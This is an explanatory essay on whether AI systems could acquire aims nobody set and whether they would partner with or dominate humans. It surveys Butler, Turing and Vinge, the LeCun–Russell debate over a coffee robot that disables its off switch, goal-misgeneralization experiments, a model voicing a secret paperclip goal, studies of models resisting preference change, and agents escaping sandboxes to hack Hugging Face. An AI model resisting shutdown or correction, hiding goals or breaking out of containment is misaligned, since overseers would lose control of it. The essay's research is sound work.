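# Partners or Masters: Whether Independent Machine Agency Could Arise Unplanned, and How It Would Treat Humans

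## The two questions and where they came from

Independent machine agency is the capacity of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue goals that no developer or user set for it. Writers have asked two questions about it, in some form, since the nineteenth century. Could it arise without anyone designing it or asking for it? And would a system that had it live with humans as a partner, or come to rule them and other species? The subject draws on computer science, the philosophy of action and evolutionary biology. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when companies began to sell AI agents, which act over many steps using tools such as a web browser rather than only answering questions.

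The question of origin is logically separate from the question of conduct, though many stories combine them by having a machine turn on people as soon as it acquires a will of its own. All four combinations are easy to imagine. A state might deliberately build a system that chooses its own ends, and find some years later that the system runs the power grid and the courts. A laboratory might deliberately build an equally free system that picks its own research problems, trades its results for computing time and accepts the laboratory's veto. Training might unintentionally lead a trading agent to pursue growth for its own sake and buy up farmland until people and wildlife had little left. An agent that maintains a public software library might, also by accident, develop a lasting concern for the library and continue to consult the human maintainers because the work goes better with them.

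Someone who is sure that machines will never acquire their own aims by accident still has reason to ask how a machine with such aims would treat humans, since somebody may build one on purpose. And evidence that machines do acquire aims by accident is not by itself evidence that those aims would be hostile.

### What the terms mean

*Agency* means steering outcomes toward an end across changing situations, and it shows most clearly when something gets in the way. In an essay in *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019), the philosopher Jon Bowen compares a dropped object, which stops when it hits the ground, with a person who wants to go further down and fetches a shovel, then perhaps a jackhammer. Calling something an agent does not imply that it is conscious. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) grant a little agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns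 the map of a room and starts itself when dust builds up. They break agency into seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the world and oneself, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control. They write that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. But they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this limit, and humans and other animals do revise their end goals.

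Whether a machine "really" has goals is disputed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs because doing so predicts what it will do. By contrast, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. Any definition based on behaviour has some of this difficulty, because two observers who have seen a system in only a few situations can reasonably disagree about which goal it was pursuing.

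A *final goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which calls final goals "terminal", points out that which goals count as final depends on where one starts. Happiness may be final for a hedonist, while another philosopher puts obedience to a moral law first. The distinction helps to define independent agency. An agent told to book a flight will form the goal of reaching the payment page. Nobody set that goal, but it serves one the user did set, and the agent drops it once the flight is booked. Agency becomes independent when the system pursues something that serves no goal anyone gave it, or keeps pursuing an instrumental goal after the task no longer requires it.

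Good behaviour is also hard to interpret because it can be either a goal in itself or a means to another goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with bad objectives may look helpful because looking helpful is useful to it.

A system is *misaligned* when it pursues ends that conflict with what developers, users or people in general want. Misalignment differs from independence, because an independent aim may be harmless and a system may go wrong while following its orders. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a system as misaligned if it finds a way to follow its instructions to the letter while defeating their purpose. The paper distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a human supplies the harmful intent and the machine may work exactly as designed.

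*Partnership* is a lasting relationship in which humans and AI systems both benefit and humans keep a real say over their own future. *Domination* is a relationship in which AI systems decide the future of humans and other species, whether through force, dependence or indifference. The difference is whether humans have that say, so humans who are comfortable and well treated but have no say still live under domination.

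### How developers make an AI agent

Much of the argument about unplanned aims depends on how developers train these systems. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text, including human writing about wanting, scheming and keeping promises. Chai and Railton stress that developers supply no rules at this stage, only a fairly generic learning algorithm and a great deal of data.

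The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developer sets the network a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and lets it try many times. A human judge or another program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Suppose three attempts out of eight pass the tests. The algorithm raises the probability of the steps the network took in those three and lowers the probability of the steps it took in the other five. It does not identify which steps led to success, so a pointless habit or a bit of cheating also becomes more likely if it occurred in a successful attempt. Finally, the developer connects the network to tools and runs it in a loop, in which the network receives the result of its last action and produces the next one until it stops or somebody stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains in ability have come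 increasingly from training after the text stage and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger networks and more data.

An aim can therefore get into a system in several ways. A designer or user can specify it, as a passenger does by giving a driverless taxi an address. Training can produce it unintentionally, because the developer chooses how to score behavior, not the aim itself, and different aims can earn the same score. It can also arise from interaction among systems. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which, according to *Math for AI safety*, came from another AI agent and not from any human. These routes can overlap, since training affects how readily one agent takes up another's suggestion.

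### From Samuel Butler to Vernor Vinge

On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, received a letter signed "Cellarius", now known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. In it Samuel Butler, later a novelist, applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to watches and steam engines. Butler proposed that usefulness to man shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Nobody has to intend the outcome, because people keep the machines that serve them best and go on giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power". Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans.

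The letter is at first cheerful about life under the machines, though it describes a form of domination. Man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better than in his present wild state, because the machines will need people to build, feed and repair them. This good treatment depends on that need, and Butler wrote that the machines will rely on humans entirely only until they can reproduce by themselves. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The prose is mock-solemn, and it is hard to say how much of it Butler meant, but the worry about dependence is serious and applies even if no machine is hostile.

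Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, returned to the theme in two 1951 talks. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both at length. In one, Turing said that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we ought to feel humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might also overtake us, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years, whereas machines might do it within the next millennium. In the other talk, which cites Butler's novel *Erewhon*, he argued that machines would soon pass "our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage, he said, we should expect them "to take control".

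Turing moves from machines' greater ability to their taking control without an argument about what the machines would want. Later writers tried to justify this step with the second species argument, which holds that humans control the world through intelligence and could lose that control to something more intelligent. Readers also disagree about Turing's tone. According to a 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog, his remarks about superhuman machines mocked dystopian fears. Gonçalves also finds them ironic, but thinks their target was intellectuals who guarded their own position. On this reading, Turing took the prospect of such machines seriously and hoped that machines taught by individuals would spread power more widely. If either reading is right, the talks are weak evidence that Turing feared for humanity, although he did call the prospect something that "can give us anxiety".

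The classic statement of partnership is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food. His case for a similar relationship between people and computers rested partly on a small experiment in 1957, when he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding figures, converting them and plotting graphs. He argued that machines could do this work faster, while people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

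Licklider admitted that one man's diary is slight evidence, but the more interesting weakness is that his partnership has a time limit. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and offered partnership as a long interim. Citing an Air Force study that put capable military machines around 1980, he allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. A partnership based on complementary skills lasts only while the skills stay complementary. The wasp and the fig tree have no such time limit because neither is becoming able to do the other's job.

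I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, came close to describing present-day training in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined brain-like networks that people would teach as they teach a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. According to a note to the essay, reinforcement is liable to produce decisions whose logic the designers do not fully understand. Good also addressed the objection that machines have no motives because they feel nothing. He replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might feel after all. He also considered a "selfish" machine that would not wish to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, which avoids the refusal but does not make the machine less selfish.

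Three years later, Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.

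Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. He complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences, and argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

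Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware was steadily improving, and saw four routes to it. Computers might become "awake", biologists might improve the human brain, interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. He thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

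This is an early version of the idea that agency could arise from interaction, and the support for it is thin. Vinge offered an analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals, but didn't explain how connections within a network would give it a goal. The phrase "waking up" also doesn't distinguish between consciousness, intelligence and agency, though a network could pursue a goal without being conscious. And a network that includes its users may be closer to a group of people with better tools than to a machine with its own goals.

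Vinge argued in both directions about how such machines would treat humans. He thought confinement was hopeless, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later give them helpful advice that also let it escape. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. He therefore looked to teams of humans and computers, citing the biologist Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism, a relation that benefits both species, is the great driving force in evolution. He had hoped to conclude that this path was clearly safer, but could not. Humans would bring the legacy of millions of years of deadly competition into any such merger, he thought, and a mind built from scratch might turn out "a much more benign entity". Vinge also recalled a rule he attributed to Good, that you should treat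 your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He thought it was a wonderful idea, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

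## The case that machines will have no aims of their own

Vinge and his friends took it for granted that a superior machine would have interests of its own to weigh against ours. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, think this is where the fear goes wrong. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind present-day AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short opinion piece for *Scientific American*, the two argued that people expect machines to seize power because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

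1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, not the goal.
2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection built those instincts into them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no such instincts, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
4. A machine would try to take over only if it had a drive to survive or to dominate.
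5. So people are very unlikely to end up under the rule of machines by accident.

Zador and LeCun never state step 4, but the conclusion depends on it, because a machine with no wish to rule might still do things that leave people with no say. They think the danger from AI comes from whoever gives the orders. They expect people to turn it into weapons and expect it to displace workers, and the worst case they imagine is armies of robots fighting a third world war under human command.

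### Apes, elephants and clever staff

The evidence that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate comes mostly from zoology. Zador and LeCun write that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight for access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. LeCun later gave a different explanation in a social-media post that The Decoder covered in *'Apex species'*. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which are very clever but not social, lack it.

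The two explanations fit together badly. Among elephants, the more sociable sex cares less about rank, and solitary male orangutans do sometimes fight. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that intelligence and the drive to dominate can exist separately, which the animal examples support. Wolves are less intelligent than apes but still have the drive, which female orangutans lack despite their intelligence. These are only a few species, though, all shaped by natural selection, so they are weak evidence about a mind with a different history.

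LeCun's other favourite example is that politicians and business leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom don't want the leader's job. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he compares future AI systems to a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better at science than their supervisor, and says "we will still be their boss".

The adviser is a weaker example than the apes. A clever adviser stays loyal partly because of a salary, a reputation and the law, and because one person can't do much alone. Most advisers don't want the top job, but some do, and some get it. LeCun has also said, in posts that Futurism reported in *Yann Thoughts*, that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". The 2019 argument relied only on nobody putting a drive to dominate into a machine. If machines also need a drive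 to submit, somebody has to work out how to build one, and the rest of us depend on their getting it right.

His recent statements keep the core of the 2019 view. At a conference in India in February 2026, which ThePrint covered in *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he added, which he thinks nobody would do. He expects superintelligent machines, but not from large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots and agents, which he ranks below a cat in intelligence. In Seoul that October, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24, he also argued that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress is gradual,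 so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear. New systems could overturn these claims about ability and pace, and LeCun himself expects machines to surpass people one day, so his argument about drives has to hold without them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the evolutionary argument more carefully in *What Does AI Want?*. He objects that the word "goal" covers two different things. An animal's goals are drives that it has in every situation and cannot bargain away, and they belong to a self that it tries to preserve. A computer system's goals are narrow and depend on the context, and without a request the system will sit there "until the end of time". He applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose markings fool a predator spreads its genes, but a language model gains nothing by misleading a user, so Boudry sees only the appearance of deception. That may well be right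 as biology, but the user is misled just as much whether or not the model gains anything.

Boudry also says he would change his mind if AI systems copied themselves in the wild and competed over millions of rounds, because natural selection could then give them real drives and an instinct for self-preservation. He supports a ban on releasing systems that replicate themselves. In his view, machines lack drives because of how people have bred them so far, and that could change. One of his readers objected that agents already pursue goals over longer and longer stretches, so the picture of a machine waiting for its next instruction becomes less accurate every year.

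### Purposes set from outside

Boudry and LeCun both allow that AI systems have goals of some kind, but Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, denies that they have agency in any meaningful sense. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems, he argues, get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. If a chatbot answers the same question in different ways, that is because its developers deliberately built in some randomness. He attributes surprising behaviour, such as the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012, to complex randomness or error. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it, as with any other tool. He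 would rename autonomous driving "automated driving", because people set the goals and rules and the car only pursues them flexibly.

Rehak's practical reason for insisting on this is that talk of independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build these systems or buy them for their own purposes. The worry is fair, but a company can be responsible for a machine that has agency, just as owners can be liable when their dogs bite someone.

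Some of the disagreement is about how to define agency. If the definition requires conscious decision, nothing a machine does could show that it has agency. If we drop that requirement and ask only whether a system steers outcomes toward an end, the rest of Rehak's claim becomes testable, and parts of it look doubtful. Even Chai and Railton's robotic vacuum cleaner has an internal representation of its situation. Determinism is weak evidence against machine agency, because human brains may be deterministic too. And designers who build randomness into a system don't thereby decide the result, just as a casino that uses dice doesn't choose the number that comes up.

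The remaining claim is that the purposes always come from outside, but causing an aim is different from choosing it. Developers cause whatever aims a system has by training it, but they do not choose the ones that training produces unintentionally. LeCun himself says that evolution built human drives into us, so those also came from outside, and we still call them ours.

A system would count as evidence against Rehak's claim only if it kept pursuing a goal that neither its developers nor its users had asked for, found new routes when blocked, and continued after its operators tried to correct it. One strange result would not be enough, since an ordinary bug can produce one. Rehak leaves some room for such a case by limiting his claim to the period "as long as there is no AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which he says would have motivation and consciousness. His argument therefore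 covers existing systems but can't establish whether later ones will acquire aims.

Even if LeCun is right that people will set every purpose a machine ever has, the machine might not leave them in charge. His critics pressed him on this point in 2019.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument from the comments on LeCun's Facebook post of the *Scientific American* piece. Elliot Olds, the commenter who began it, wrote that people who worry about AI seeking power think it could do so without an instinct for power, because power and survival help with almost any goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. His example was an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist being shut down because it couldn't make money while off.

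Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then offered a toy example in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. The example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The model also contains a "human" who might switch the robot off, and a button the robot can use to switch off the human.

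Let *R* be the value of the coffee, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it presses the button, and the button always works and pressing it doesn't reduce the reward, its expected reward is *R*, which is higher whenever *p* is above zero. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button even if the human is very unlikely to interfere. The robot's only goal was to fetch the coffee, and Russell stressed that nobody had given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

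Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him for a response, and LeCun gave five:

- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
- One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
- Competent designers would keep a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, much as education and law reshape what people want.
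- Any machine is physically vulnerable, however intelligent. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The answer about the delivered coffee still implies that the robot protects itself until the job is done, and some jobs, such as Olds's stock trading, never finish. The virus example can support either side, since a virus kills people without wanting to dominate them.

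Safeguards are a better reply. If the designer attaches a penalty *c* to pressing the button, the robot presses it only when *pR* is greater than *c*, so a large enough penalty stops the robot from pressing the button. But the penalty also has to cover the many other acts with the same effect, such as hiding the switch or locking the kitchen door. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

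Zador questioned whether attacking the human was the best solution. A robot that is not all-powerful risks retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built for the purpose. In the toy model, if *q* is the chance that retaliation stops the coffee, the robot presses the button only when *q* is smaller than *p*, and Zador evidently thought it almost never would be. An all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador then compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. He is probably right that killing would seldom be the best plan, but with the force field example he conceded Russell's more important point, that a robot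 with no survival instinct may still have reason to put itself beyond human control.

LeCun replied that cars without brakes would be deadly too, but that nobody is foolish enough to leave them out. He added that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate. This inference seems weak. A solitary animal like the orangutan may fail to seek power simply because power would be of little use to it.

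The argument then turned to whether people really do leave out safeguards. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share our values, and Russell replied that we do so "all the time". The usual method in AI assumes that the designer knows the right objective and fixes it in advance. Social media companies, for example, had told their systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion too. He saw this as the normal process of correction. Russell saw it as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. Both descriptions are accurate, because Facebook did fix the mistake, but only after it had run the system on the public. The system had no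 means of resisting the repair.

When LeCun wrote that existential threats have to be designed as such, Russell brought up climate change. He argued that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet they maximised profit and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. This example supports his point less clearly than the one about clicks, because the people who run these companies have all the evolved drives that Zador and LeCun describe.

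LeCun's final argument was that almost no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. He compared the debate to "arguing about the sex of angels" because nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world.

Near the end he listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train the finer points by interaction, as with children. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence and had a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

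The coffee robot suggests how the "somehow" might happen. If people rewrite its objective so that it makes tea, it will deliver less coffee, so a robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee has the same reason to prevent the rewrite as to prevent being switched off. LeCun's remedy works on machines that are too weak to resist it or not inclined to. He could reply that people will have practiced correcting weak machines for years before they build strong ones. Bengio addressed roughly this hope in his closing message. He wrote that as agents grow more powerful, it becomes easier for them to exploit a gap between their objectives and the common good, and each mistake does more harm, which leaves less time to notice and react.

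In 2019, Bengio found merit on both sides. He later became one of the field's most alarmed researchers, warning in particular of self-preservation and deception, but in January 2026 he said that his new research had made him more hopeful "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *Fortune*). By November, in an interview with CBS News, he was warning of "huge dangers" again.

### Harm without a drive to dominate

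The claim that machines inherit no drive to dominate holds up fairly well. Russell did not dispute it, and his example depends on the robot having no such drive. But the claim needs a qualification that matters more now than in 2019. Language models learn from text written by humans, and Boudry accepts that these models can mimic deceptive humans. A system with no evolutionary past might therefore still act like an evolved creature in some situations.

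Step 4, the claim that a machine would take over only if it had such a drive, fails. Zador and LeCun's replies were about whether designers would include safeguards and whether an attack would be worthwhile, and neither shows that a machine without the drive would do no harm. However, Russell's result applies only to a machine that maximises a fixed objective and can easily disable whoever might stop it. LeCun was right that a trained network does not consult its training objective as it works, and this is still broadly true of language models. Whether training nevertheless produces systems that behave like the coffee robot is an empirical question. LeCun's other remark, that no machine could devise new strategies in the real world, is out of date, as AI agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

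LeCun is unmoved by that incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed computing environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". They may be, but if he has described the agents correctly, they broke into another organisation's computers without any drive to dominate. His confidence in 2019 also assumed that people clever enough to build such machines would not be careless enough to leave out the safeguards. Yet in 2026 he described the sandboxes as "leaky and horribly designed" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

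## How a machine could acquire aims nobody planned

LeCun was right that a trained network does not look up its training objective while it works. But the numbers inside the network still determine what it does, and the developers did not write them. The developers chose a scoring rule, and training found numbers that scored well. If those numbers amount to an aim, it may not be the one the developers had in mind.

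There are four main accounts of how an unplanned aim could arise. Training can reward persistence, systems can pick up human motives from human writing, selection can favour systems that spread, and customers can pay for systems that act independently. The evidence is much stronger for some of these accounts than for others.

### Training that rewards persistence

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between two meanings of "goal", the objective for which developers select a system and whatever the system itself tries to bring about. The two may differ, and a system may have no goal of its own. Insects, for example, sustain complicated societies by instinct, without understanding what their behaviour is for.

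Ngo does not think intelligence automatically produces goals either. He lists six abilities that make up goal-directed agency: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to distant and long-term effects, internal unity, and flexibility when circumstances change. He argues that a system develops these only if training selects for them. He can imagine a language model that answers questions no human can but has none of the six.

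The trouble starts when developers train systems on long tasks in open-ended surroundings. The argument then goes like this:

1. Attempts that plan ahead and work around obstacles succeed more often, so training makes that kind of behaviour more likely.
2. The system comes to steer toward some target that goes with success in training.
3. Several different targets would have earned the same score, and the score cannot tell them apart.
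4. In a new situation the targets diverge, and the system competently pursues one that nobody chose.

Ngo adds that an agent's goals may also grow in scale. An agent that always did well by gathering resources in a small simulated world might carry over the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible" to a much larger one. He cites humans as a precedent, since some people care about events several centuries away even though evolution never selected them for it.

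Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described a more specific version in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training is a search for a network that scores well, and they suggested it might find one that runs its own search, comparing possible plans against an objective it represents internally. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Ngo thinks this is a promising start but finds the idea of explicit representation slippery, and he asks what a human brain represents explicitly.

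The clearest evidence for steps 3 and 4 comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the far right, beside a wall. The team then moved it to random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, even though the reward contained no mistake.

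The agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to go to the wall. To find out, the team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the agent had learned two wrong targets, one in the part that chooses actions and another in the part that estimates reward.

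"Going right" could be a reflex rather than a goal. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate the two in a simpler grid world. For each path an agent took, they calculated how probable it would be if the agent were a goal-seeker and if it were a device with fixed responses. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for an agent that reliably went to where its goal used to be, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The method requires listing the possible goals in advance, which is easy on a grid but infeasible for a large language model.

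In another of their games, an agent kept pursuing an instrumental goal after it had stopped being useful. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

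The CoinRun failure was easy to repair. It became much rarer once Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Without such variety, the failure is nearly complete. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline. In one case it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by a different method went back for the coin.

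The repair works because the developer can easily see which two things to separate, the coin and the wall. This is harder with an assistant, because pleasing users also helps them in most conversations, and a developer may not notice the ones where it doesn't.

The agency in these experiments is real but very limited. The agent skilfully pursues a goal that nobody set, but only until the level is over. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers, and nothing in it shows a goal growing in scale. Ngo's version of the second species argument has four main premises, and he is least confident in the premise that advanced AI systems will be agents with long-term, large-scale goals. He concedes that his reasoning may lean too heavily on the human case. Even most human goals are limited in scope, so someone who wants to buy milk doesn't start working to prevent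 fires when the shop burns down.

### Motives from human text

Language models have another possible source of aims, because they begin by learning to predict what people wrote. If a story is about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, a network has to keep track of what he wants and what his friend doesn't know in order to continue it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which compares such a network to an author with an enormous cast of characters. On its account, later training selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant, which can carry over traits of the humans and fictional machines in the text. Anthropic's short companion piece, *Persona selection model*, says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

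In one example from Marks and colleagues, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so the model evidently took it from the text it was first trained on. Because the researchers had already told the model that it had a secret, the example shows where the content of a goal might come from but doesn't show that Claude had one.

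In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the writing about AI in a model's training data shapes its choices. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI, and then gave each model thousands of short scenarios in which it acted as an AI assistant. Every scenario offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action with an obvious attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

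| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So what people write about AI affects which answers a model picks, though the extra stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect, which did not carry over to new scenarios. After the usual further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training can more easily remove a fault that a model has learned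 clearly. These results come from small models choosing between two answers, so they do not show whether a model would act to avoid shutdown.

### Whether language models want anything consistently

If a model were only repeating bits of other people's opinions, its choices should contradict one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions by having 23 language models choose between pairs of possible outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

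They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* averages 1 and *y* averages 0, and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better one such set of values predicts all the answers, the more coherent the preferences are.

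Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. In over 60 per cent of their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they valued most.

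Some of the values were ugly. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted numbers that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences changed. But most of them were strongly averse to power gained by force. Mazeika and colleagues also note that none of this shows a model actively resisting correction.

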